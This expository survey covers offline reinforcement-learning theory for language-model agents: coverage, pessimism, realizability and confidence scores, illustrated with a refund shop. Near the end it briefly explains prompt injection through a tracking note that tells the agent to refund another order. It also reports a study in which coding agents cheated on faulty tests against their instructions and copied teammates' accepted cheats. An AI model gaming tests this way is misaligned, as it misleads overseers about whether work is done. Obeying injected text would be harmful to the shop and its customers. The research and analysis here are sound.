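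The bound also applies to the exact best fit, which real training only approximates. With plain stochastic gradient descent, coverage can worsen in proportion to response length. Rescaling the gradients removes this effect in the linear models that Chen and colleagues analyze. In one of their experiments, small transformers were trained to find paths through two kinds of graph, mixed 90 to 10, that required opposite rules and were too hard for the models to tell apart. The fit to the training distribution improved throughout, but coverage improved and then worsened as the models came to fit the common rule better and the rarer one worse.

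A developer usually can't calculate a model's coverage profile, because the calculation needs two probabilities for each response and the developer can look up only the model's. The other, from the comparator or the training distribution, is unknown. Training a model to copy a teacher model is an exception, because the teacher's probabilities are available. For choosing among a few checkpoints, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that penalizes a checkpoint when another assigns far higher probability to many held-out examples. The tournament finds a checkpoint close to the best of the group but does not show how good the best one is.

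Response coverage seems easier to measure because one can sample responses and check them, but the estimate is imprecise when no sampled response is correct. If 64 samples contain no correct response, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.6% at 95% confidence, so the expected number of samples per success could be anywhere from 22 to infinity.

### When the scores are also uncertain

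A shop would not have perfect scores. It would use a *reward model*, a trained predictor of how good a response is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do with samples from a base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the base model's own samples, and coverage by the average ratio

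$$C^{\pi^\star}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the comparator. For any method, and any attainable coverage level $C^\star$ of at least 16, there is a problem with a comparator at or below that level on which

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac14\sqrt{C^\star\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If a reward model's typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε² = 0.0025), the unavoidable loss in the worst case is 0.05 at a coverage level of 16, 0.125 at 100, and 0.25 at 400. More sampling does not reduce these losses.

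If the comparator always gives one particular response, and the base model gives it 1% of the time, the coverage level is 100. If the reward model is wrong by 0.5 on that response and exact on all the others, its mean squared error is only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. A reward model can therefore be accurate on typical samples and still have a large error on the response that the search is looking for. As with the rarely tried refund procedures, the remedy is to observe more outcomes for that response. Huang and Block's group also propose a pessimistic selection method that can match the limit up to constant factors.

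### How training can destroy coverage

Post-training changes the base model's probabilities before deployment, usually through reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. Because the policy that generates these samples changes during training, its current coverage determines whether they still include good responses.

Coverage can get worse even as average reward rises. REINFORCE, the basic method behind several popular training algorithms, adjusts each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, and a second response has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2. The remaining third of the probability is spread thinly over many responses with reward 0. The average reward is about 0.62. The first update raises the second response's score by 0.142 units and the best response's by only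 0.064. After renormalization, the best response is slightly less likely than before, although the average reward has gone up.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can be extreme. In their single-prompt example, the base model's response coverage is at most 6, so the optimal response has a probability of at least 1/6. Before REINFORCE can settle within ε of the best reward, response coverage must rise to the order of $e^{c/\sqrt\varepsilon}$ for some constant c. If c were 1 and ε were 0.01, it would then take about 22,000 samples on average to draw an optimal response. This *coverage collapse* also increases the number of training steps needed, because a response that is almost never sampled contributes almost nothing to the update. Best-of-N sampling from the base model would solve the same problem with a handful of samples.

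The proof uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so noise does not cause the result. The average reward keeps rising while coverage gets worse, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the problem. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent the collapse either. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the best reward, and a weak penalty starts to pull the policy back only after coverage has collapsed.

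The proposed remedy is to strongly penalize departure from the most recent policy instead of from the base model. After each round of training, the current policy becomes the new reference, a step called the *reference reset*. In the ideal version, each round multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where r is the response's reward and η is the step size, and then renormalizes. The optimal responses have the largest multiplier, so their total probability never falls.

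Real training only approximates these rounds, and the guarantee holds only if the errors are very small. With response coverage of 6, η = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, training takes 249 rounds, and each must end within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ from its ideal result. If they all do, then for at least 80% of prompts, every policy during training produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did. This tolerance is probably much stricter than practice requires. But the theorem still depends on how training went, which a shop that buys access to a finished model is unlikely to know. The deployed policy may have better coverage than the base model or much worse.

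### From responses to trajectories

These results treat a whole response as one action, but a refund agent takes many. The probability of a trajectory under the comparator π, divided by its probability under the behavior policy $\pi_D$, is a product over steps:

$$\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\pi_D}(\tau)}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_D(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

The environment's own probabilities cancel because they are the same for both policies. Small differences at each step therefore multiply.

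| Ratio at each step | Ratio after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 117 |
| 2 | about 10¹⁵ |

Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. If a method estimates a policy's value by reweighting whole logged trajectories, the amount of data needed for its guarantee grows in proportion to the ratio in the right-hand column. That amount stays manageable only if the ratio at each step is within about 1/H of 1, which limits the learner to policies very close to the one that produced the log.

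Success rates shrink in the same way. An agent that acts correctly 90% of the time at each of 40 steps, and cannot repair a mistake, completes 0.9⁴⁰ or about 1.5% of its tasks, which is about 68 attempts per success. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where one can discard the failed attempts. Outside a simulator, best-of-N over trajectories needs a way to undo every attempt but the one it keeps, and in the refund shop the failed attempts include payments to the wrong customer and orders that no longer exist.

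An agent that can repair its mistakes completes more tasks. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten errors, each step is effectively 99% reliable, and it completes 67% of the tasks. This gain applies only to errors that can still be corrected once they become visible.

### Whether shared states help

Jiang and Xie describe a case in which the growth in the table is misleading. A process has one state and two actions. The logged policy picks each action with equal probability, while the comparator always picks the first. Over 50 steps, the trajectory ratio is 2⁵⁰. But about half of all logged steps show the first action in the only state, so a modest log is enough to evaluate the comparator.

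Jia and colleagues define a coefficient for each view. Trajectory coverage is the largest ratio over whole trajectories, and state-action coverage is the largest ratio over state-action pairs at a given step. State-action coverage never exceeds trajectory coverage, and it can be exponentially smaller because it pools all the trajectories that pass through a pair. In the one-state example, state-action coverage is 2.

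They also show that a log with only final outcomes can be nearly as useful as one that scores every step. A learner can fit step-by-step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. The resulting error in a policy's value is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the state-action coverage of that policy, $\mathcal R$ the set of candidate reward functions and n the number of logged trajectories. The data needed grows like H³, which is 125,000 for 50 steps. That is a lot, but still about ten billion times smaller than 2⁵⁰. The set $\mathcal R$ must contain the true reward function. For the refund shop this is good news about the log's format, because recording whether each case ended well could be enough if the states are covered.

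Whether they are covered depends on how a state is defined. If a state is the whole conversation so far, only one path leads to it. The probability of a state-action pair at the last step is then the probability of the whole trajectory, so the two coefficients are equal and pooling no longer has an advantage.

To regain coverage, the developer needs a summary that drops the wording of a conversation and keeps everything that affects what happens next. "Order verified, photograph received, damage visible, nothing paid" might be such a summary, and thousands of conversations could share it. But a customer whom the agent has already refused twice may react differently to the next question. Adding the number of refusals makes the summary more accurate but leaves fewer conversations in each state. The comparator would also have to choose from the summary alone, whereas a language model responds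 to the full text. The player's position is enough in a grid game, and the contents of the files may come close in a coding task, but conversations with people are harder to summarize this way.

Shared features also let data from some state-action pairs inform estimates for others, as in the linear penalty of pessimistic value iteration. Jiang and Xie show that the logged data may then only need to cover the comparator policy's average feature vector. This requires the linear model to be correct, which is not guaranteed when the features are a language model's embeddings.

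### What multi-turn experiments have found

No experiment has measured these coefficients for an agent that deals with real customers. Researchers have instead measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. When k is large, pass@k indicates which tasks the policy can solve at all.

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) tracked pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while simulated robots learned from demonstrations. Like a tool-using agent, a robot works in a closed loop, because each action changes what it observes next. For large k, pass@k peaked early in training and then fell, while the success rate of single attempts kept rising. The robots became more reliable from starting positions they already handled well, but lost their small chance of success from difficult ones. On a threading task, Sun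 and colleagues took an early and a final checkpoint with similar single-attempt success, collected the same number of attempts from each, and retrained on the successful ones. The early checkpoint led to a policy that succeeded in 37.1% of single attempts and at least once in 32 attempts from 88.6% of starting positions, compared with 32.1% and 81.2% for the final checkpoint. The paper presents pass@k as a diagnostic for simulators that can be reset, not as a way to run robots.

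For language-model agents, the number of turns also matters. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so an agent limited to one search can't look up the answer however often it tries. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. They then trained versions of the model on 200 other questions, one by imitating expert trajectories and another by reinforcement learning.

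| Model | Questions solved at least once | Gained over the base model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77 | | |
| Imitation of experts | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning did not cause a collapse here, but its gain over the base model is weak evidence, since six changes would split at least that unevenly by chance 22% of the time. The difference between the two training methods is clearer. Of the ten questions that only one method solved, reinforcement learning solved nine, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitating correct demonstrations apparently made some solutions harder to reach.

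*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared single actions with whole trajectories on command-line tasks. Under the base model, the average negative log-probability was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. But the differences added up over whole trajectories. For the trained agent's successful trajectories, the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the base model's reached about 228, a ratio of roughly 10⁹⁹, compared with 26 for the base model's own successful trajectories.

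The ratio of 10⁹⁹ applies to the exact text, including the model's reasoning, so two trajectories that issue the same commands after differently worded reasoning count as different. A ratio that large therefore doesn't by itself show that the base model could never do what the trained agent does. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can cover correct answers much better than it covers any particular wording of them. Success rates on a multi-turn coding benchmark support this reading. A 4-billion-parameter base model solved 48.3% of tasks within eight attempts, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 59.0%. Ratios over exact text are probably a poor guide to which tasks an agent can complete, and nobody has a standard way to compute them over what the text accomplishes.

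Zhu and colleagues also looked for the source of the improvement. Given the same state, the trained model chose a better next action than the base model in only 46.8% of coding states and 42.8% of states in a grid game. After the experimenters inserted a wrong action, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%. When both models continued from these errors, the trained one finished 38.5% of the coding tasks against 22.9% for the base model. With a quarter of the usual turns, the trained model did worse than the base model on the coding benchmark, at 29.2% against 34.0%. The training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which requires extra turns and mistakes that can be undone. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is a poor fit for financial and database operations, where a single action may be irreversible.

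A developer can still turn a model's coverage into a log's coverage by running the model's samples in a test copy of the shop and recording each outcome. The base model is then the behavior policy. If one run in 68 succeeds, 10,000 runs produce about 150 successful trajectories, along with thousands of failures that help estimate the value of the mistakes. Nothing irreversible happens, and a confidence bound can apply to the outcomes because they are actually observed. But they are observed in the test copy, where the customers are simulated and no money moves.

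## Realizability and the assumption of a fixed environment

A developer who has recorded thousands of runs in a test copy of the shop still has to estimate value from them. A guarantee requires that the learner search a class of functions containing the right one, and that the real shop behave like the copy. With a language-model agent, it isn't obvious which function the class must contain.

### Which function the class must contain

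| Function | What the class must contain, for the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Value function | The true chance that a case ends well, for every conversation so far and every possible next message or call |
| Reward model | The correct score for every finished case |
| Environment model | The true probability of every reply from the tools and the customer |
| Policy | The distribution of text that the training data came from |

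The pessimism proofs assume that the learner's function class can represent the true value function exactly, or the true environment model in a variant that learns the environment directly. The best-of-N results bound the reward model's average error and don't require the model to be exact. The coverage results of Chen and colleagues make an assumption about the policy, namely that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the training distribution exactly.

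A class can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A model might match the clerks' writing perfectly and still give no estimate of how often an immediate refund is right. Chen and colleagues also report that next-token training can reach good coverage with a badly misspecified class, even one in which no model has low cross-entropy. This relaxes the assumption about text but not the one about value functions.

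An environment model is the most useful of the four. Jiang and Xie show that if a developer has a class of environment models that contains the true one, they can use it to build an approximately Bellman-complete class of value functions. This is only partly feasible for the refund agent, because the payment system's source code determines its replies, but the developer has no comparable specification of how customers behave.

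Realizability is also hard to check. Suppose a developer has two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. Jiang and Xie explain that the standard methods can't identify it from the log without a further class of helper functions to separate inconsistency from randomness in the data. Pairwise comparison works without the helper functions, but its coverage condition is much harder to interpret.

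### A log that covers every policy and is still not enough

In ordinary prediction, plenty of data and a function class that contains the right function are enough. *Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved that they are not enough for offline reinforcement learning, as other researchers had conjectured two years earlier.

Their example contains one real decision, between two options. If we ignore discounting and scale rewards so that the largest possible total is 1, option 1 gives a known reward of 3/8. Option 2 leads to one of the *planted* states, which are a hidden subset of a very large set of intermediate states. A planted state leads to a reward of 1 with probability α, and otherwise to no reward. No policy can reach the unplanted states, but the log includes them. An unplanted state leads to a final state Z with probability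 β, and otherwise to no reward. The log never includes the reward at Z.

The learner has to decide which of two worlds it is in.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged frequency of reward 1, Z, nothing | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |
| Better option | Option 1 (3/8 against 1/4) | Option 2 (1/2 against 3/8) |

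The logged frequencies are identical, so counting outcomes doesn't help. The learner would need to see an intermediate state several times to find out whether it is planted, and with enough states, almost none repeat.

Realizability holds in a very strong form. The reward at Z makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable, so the class needs only two functions, one for each world, and each gives the correct values of every policy in its world. Coverage holds too, since no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the log does. Even so, any algorithm will suffer a substantial loss in one of the worlds unless the number of records grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. If the states are conversations, no log could be large enough, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 pieces.

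Bellman completeness is the condition that fails. Applying world 1's Bellman operator once to world 2's value function gives 1/4 for planted states and 3/4 for unplanted ones. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for every possible planted subset, so the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to the number of states.

Foster and Krishnamurthy's group attribute the trouble to *over-coverage*, meaning that irrelevant records do harm when nothing in the log marks them as irrelevant. A refund log pooled from several shops, without the shops' names, might well have this problem. The group also prove a version of the result in which real policies produced all the data. In that version, the required number of records grows roughly as the cube root of the number of states, unless it is already exponential in the coverage coefficient or in the number of steps that matter.

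### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

Adding completeness solves the problem in the version-space theorem, which also assumes realizability for every policy. But many practical algorithms estimate only Q*, the value function of the best policy. One example is Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the log lacks. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that completeness, coverage of the best policy and a function class containing Q* are together not enough.

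In their construction, the agent first chooses between two actions with average rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads through a large group of states to place B, and the worse one leads through another large group to place A. The log contains only one final action, which gives a reward of 1 at B and 0 at A. At A, two other actions are available that do not appear in the log. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2. The best policy goes to B and takes the logged action, and the log covers this policy within a factor of 2.

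All four candidate value functions give the same value to every state on the way, because A is also worth 1 to someone who knows which untried action to take. A learner therefore can't tell from the values which first action leads to B. It can tell from the immediate rewards, but with Δ = 0.01 it needs on the order of 10,000 records. A learner that guesses the first action and then sensibly sticks to the logged one loses about half a point on average, whereas confusing two actions whose values differ by 0.01 usually loses only 0.01.

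Liu, Snyder and Wei also distinguish two rules called pessimism. Suppose two value functions fit the log. The first function assigns 1 to paying a refund and 0 to refusing. The second assigns 0.49 to paying and 0.51 to refusing. One rule adopts the function whose best action has the lowest value. That is the second function, so the agent refuses, and it loses 1 if the first function is true. The other rule picks the action with the best worst-case value, which is to pay, and the agent loses at most 0.02. The proofs earlier in this account use worst cases for policies, but work based on Q* often uses the more dangerous rule of adopting a single value function.

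Their upper bound on the loss has two parts: an estimation error that shrinks with more data, and a "decision complexity" that measures how hard it is to act well on what remains uncertain. Additional structure can limit the decision complexity, such as a clear gap between the best action and every other. A language-model agent can hardly satisfy this condition, since two refund messages that differ by a comma are equally good. An objective that penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy suits language models better, but the guarantee then applies to the modified objective.

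*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) uses strong regularization and assumes a class that contains the best policy's coverage ratios, instead of assuming completeness. Jiang and Xie report that the data required grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss, so halving that loss takes 64 times as much data.

### When a wrong class makes the bound empty

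No class is exactly right in practice, so the useful question is how much a small misfit costs. Take a candidate value function f, and let $J_f(\pi)$ be the value it implies for policy π. Jiang and Xie derive

$$|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}\,\|f-\mathcal T^{\pi}f\|_{D},$$

where the last factor is the root-mean-square violation of the Bellman equation over the log. Part of that violation comes from limited data and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The rest, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$, remains because the class contains nothing better, and no amount of data reduces it.

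With γ = 0.95 and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ = 0.01, the permanent part of the bound is as follows.

| Coverage coefficient | Permanent error allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 |

If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once the coverage coefficient reaches 25. At a coefficient of 25, the misfit would have to be 0.001 to reduce the permanent error to 0.1.

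A small misfit on the logged data can cause a much larger error in the policy's estimated value, not just a loose bound on it. Suppose f exceeds its Bellman backup by 0.1 in 1% of logged situations and matches it elsewhere, which gives a root-mean-square misfit of 0.01. If the new policy spends 25% of its steps in those situations, the misfit averages 0.025 per step. Over 20 effective steps, f overstates the policy's value by 0.5.

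Pessimism makes the misfit harder to handle. If every candidate in the class fits the log worse than chance would explain, the version-space algorithm may discard the best one as too inconsistent with the data, and the minimum over the remaining candidates may no longer be a lower bound on a policy's value. The developer can loosen the threshold, but has to know by how much. Even then, the selected policy may visit situations where the misfit is far larger than on the log.

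### Where an open tool environment breaks the proof

The proofs use the assumption of a fixed environment in one step, where they use the average of $r+\gamma f(s')$ over logged cases to estimate the same average over future cases with the same state and action. Agents with tools can violate this assumption in several ways.

Part of the database may be hidden, such as a fraud flag that the agent can't see through its tools. The next state then depends on more than the logged state and action. Theory for partially observed processes handles this by treating the whole history as the state, but that leads to the exponential coverage ratios described above. Jiang and Xie mention newer conditions, belief coverage and outcome coverage, but they consider general guarantees in this setting a hard problem that researchers have only recently begun to study.

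The problem is worse if the clerks could see the flag but the log doesn't record it, as with the unlogged photographs. If the clerks refunded 80% of cases, all correctly, and refused the rest, the success rate of refunding everyone could be anything from 80% to 100%. Narrowing that range requires assumptions from causal inference about how the hidden information influenced the clerks.

When an interface changes, the average over the logged data remains an accurate estimate for the old interface but not for the new one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, give the example of a booking agent fine-tuned on Delta's website that then has to use Frontier's, where seat selection and payment work differently. *Robust* decision processes address such changes by replacing the single environment with a set of possible ones. The goal is then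 to find the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set.

If each reply differs from the logged process with probability at most 2%, a 20-step conversation has at least a 67% chance of containing no changed replies. The success rate can then fall by at most 33 percentage points, and the robust guarantee has to allow for that loss even if nothing changes. But a renamed field can make every call to a tool fail, and a set of possible environments wide enough to include that may leave no useful bound. The robust theory is also less developed for large problems. Jiang and Xie describe most of it as limited to small numbers of states, and when they adapt the alternating pessimistic algorithm to it, their proof works only if the possible environments share the same transitions and differ only in rewards.

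One can instead treat interfaces as random draws from a population. Zhang and colleagues suggest a guarantee that an agent completes bookings on at least 80% of airline websites. A perfect record on 14 randomly chosen sites would support that claim at 95% confidence. The sample size is the number of sites, however many bookings the agent makes on each.

If the agent is given a new tool that doesn't appear in the logged data, the coverage term becomes infinite for any comparator that uses it. Robust theory can't make up for the missing outcomes, so the developer must collect data on the tool or forbid its use. Forbidding it may not fully restore the old process, because if the tool's description stays in the prompt, every context the agent reads differs from the logged ones.

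Customers react to the policy. If word spreads that the agent pays without asking for a photograph, more people will send false claims, and the clerks' log gives little evidence of how many. The environment then depends on the policy, so the problem becomes a game. Jiang and Xie report that even in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the log must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the other might use, not just against the other's equilibrium strategy. A shop would need records of its planned refund rule facing every kind of customer trick. The result also assumes that the players are opponents, which most customers are not.

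An attacker can also use *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads. For instance, a courier's tracking note might contain an instruction to refund another order. An average over past notes gives no information about how the agent will handle a note written to defeat it. In principle, robust theory can include every possible note in its uncertainty set, but the worst case is then roughly the worst thing the agent's tools allow. The bound improves only if the developer limits what those tools can do.

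### Agents that behave differently in company

Other agents are part of the environment too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the faulty test in a forbidden way counted as cheating.

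OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 4 of 60 runs when it worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Applied to the 60 solo runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence lower bound of 77% on the share of honest runs. The bound is sound for solo work, but the share was 6% when the model could see a cheat that had been accepted. The model's weights never changed, so its policy, meaning its mapping from contexts to actions, was the same throughout. The contexts did change, and the solo runs included none of the new ones.

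A single sentence in the instructions can affect whether agents cheat. The team instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With no cheat in view, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when Vaid removed it. Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

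The agents' choices were also not independent. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A confidence margin calculated as if 256 connected agents were 256 independent trials would be too small.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. When agents could see one accepted cheat, cheating rose from 9% to 86% of runs for gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem given to the networks. Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test.

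Exposure may also matter less outside the laboratory. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How much a restricted setting restores

Developers can restrict the environment. If the agent may choose only among five fixed refund procedures, realizability holds by construction because a table of five averages can represent the true values. For longer tasks, Jiang and Xie show that realizability alone can be enough if the learner sorts situations into fixed categories and gives each category a single value. The short summaries of a refund case described earlier could serve as categories if the true value depends only on the summary and the log covers the simplified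 process that the categories define.

Sandboxes help in two ways. First, many software tools are deterministic once the database contents are fixed. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that their impossibility result depends on random transitions, and that with deterministic ones, realizability and coverage of all policies are enough. Second, a sandbox lets the developer restore a saved state and try again. Coverage and realizability for every policy are then enough even when transitions are random. In the two-world example, 96 fresh trials of option 2 would identify the right world with 95% confidence, however many intermediate states there are.

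A sandbox has to control what the agent reads as well as what it can do. Vaid's agents each had a private copy of the task, five tools and at most 20 tool calls, but cheating still spread through a file they were allowed to open. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Customer behavior is harder to hold fixed than software. A shop can freeze its tool versions and retest after every update, but it may have to rely only on recent cases to account for changes in how customers behave. If it uses the last 50 cases instead of 400, the margin it subtracts from an observed success rate grows from 0.06 to 0.17.

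## Why an agent's confidence score is not a lower bound on its value

The margins in the refund shop's bounds come from counting how cases ended. A language-model agent can attach a confidence score to its next action without any such counts, and a developer might want to use that score in place of the missing bound. But the score would have to meet the condition that the pessimism proofs place on $R^-(a)$, the number by which the rule ranks option a:

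$$\Pr\big[R^-(a)\le R(a)\ \text{for every option } a\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The true value $R(a)$ is how well things turn out under an option, whether that option is a refund procedure, a single action or a whole policy. A confidence score may measure something else, such as how predictable the agent's wording is. Even a score that measures outcomes usually estimates an average, so it is too high for some options and too low for others.

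### Five kinds of score

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares the available methods by the access and computation they require. The computation figures below are for a run of 50 steps.

| Score | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How predictable the text is to the model | Output probabilities | Almost none |
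| Agreement between samples | How often repeated attempts mean the same thing | Text only | About 500 generations, at ten per step |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | Text only | One short line per step |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several trained variants differ | Usually the model's weights | About 250 evaluations, with five variants |
| Internal probe | A small classifier's reading of the model's activations | Activations and labeled examples | Almost none after training |

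Sampling takes more work than the table suggests, because someone or something must also decide which samples mean the same thing, and ten samples make 45 pairs to compare at every step. Outside a simulator, resampling whole trajectories has the same problem as best-of-N, because the agent can't always undo its actions. Token probabilities and probes take less computation, but Oh and colleagues point out that most frontier models don't consistently provide token probabilities, and probes need access to a model's internals. Lin and colleagues also found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can distinguish right actions from wrong ones in long runs with tools.

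Ensembles come closest to measuring epistemic uncertainty. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model drawn from a set of plausible models. The entropy H of the average prediction, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, then splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb E_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta\mid x).$$

The first part is the average uncertainty within each model, and the second part, called mutual information, is the disagreement between models. Suppose two equally plausible models predict whether a refund is correct. If both give 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement, which more data could resolve. A deployed agent normally has one set of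 parameters, so the second part is zero however little relevant data the model was trained on. Developers can approximate the disagreement by training several small sets of add-on weights for the same base model, but these variants all share that model's pretraining.

### Wording and ignorance

Suppose an agent is certain to approve a refund but has four equally likely ways of phrasing the message. The entropy of its message is 2 bits, even though the decision is not in doubt. If the agent instead issues the same call with the wrong order number 99% of the time and the right call 1% of the time, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Total probability also falls with length. If each token (word piece) has probability 0.99, a message of ten tokens has a total probability of 90%, and a message of 300 tokens has a total probability of 5%.

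*Semantic entropy* removes some of this distortion by grouping samples with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. This works less well for actions, whose equivalence depends on the task. Lin and colleagues note that differently written database queries may return the same result, and that identical calls may have different effects if the database has changed in between.

Even perfect grouping leaves the score ambiguous. Suppose the agent starts by looking up the order half the time and by asking for a photograph the other half. Both may be fine, or the shop's rules may require one of them. Oh and colleagues observe that high entropy at a single step can mean either that several actions are valid or that the agent doesn't know the right one. A developer who subtracted this entropy as a penalty would mark down situations in which the agent has several good actions.

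### Agreement between models that share errors

If ten samples from a model all give the same answer, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the model gives that answer at least 74% of the time. This lower bound is valid, but it applies to how often the model repeats the answer, which may be wrong.

Asking different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the analysis controlled for shared developers.

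*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If each model's errors have the same variance, averaging three forecasts with this correlation leaves 85% of the error variance of a single forecast, compared with 33% if the errors were independent. Adding more models with the same correlation could not bring the figure below 77%. These are older models, but Kim and colleagues' finding gives little reason to expect that better accuracy alone will make errors more independent.

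A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A lower bound computed as the average score minus the spread between models fails when all the models make the same confident mistake. The spread is then close to zero, so the "bound" is nearly as high as the mistaken score. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a score is right than disagreement is that it's uncertain. Using a second model as a judge doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because the judges mark errors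 they share with those models as correct.

### Tools, customers and questions

Oh and colleagues describe an agent's run as a chain of actions $A_i$, observations $O_i$ and environment states $E_i$. If U is an entropy, and each state follows deterministically from what came before, the uncertainty of the whole run is

$$U(\text{run})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\big].$$

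The first term covers the task and the customer's opening message. Each later turn adds a term for the agent's action and another for the reply to it. Most earlier methods estimate only the action terms.

The reply terms are hard to estimate because the replies come from the payment system, the courier or the customer. The agent's model can assign a probability to a customer's message, but this is only the model's prediction and can differ from the true probability that the customer sends it. Oh and colleagues compared the two on τ²-bench, where the simulated customer's true probabilities are known, and found that the agent's estimates differed markedly from them. The same comparison can't be made with a human customer, because the true probabilities are unknown.

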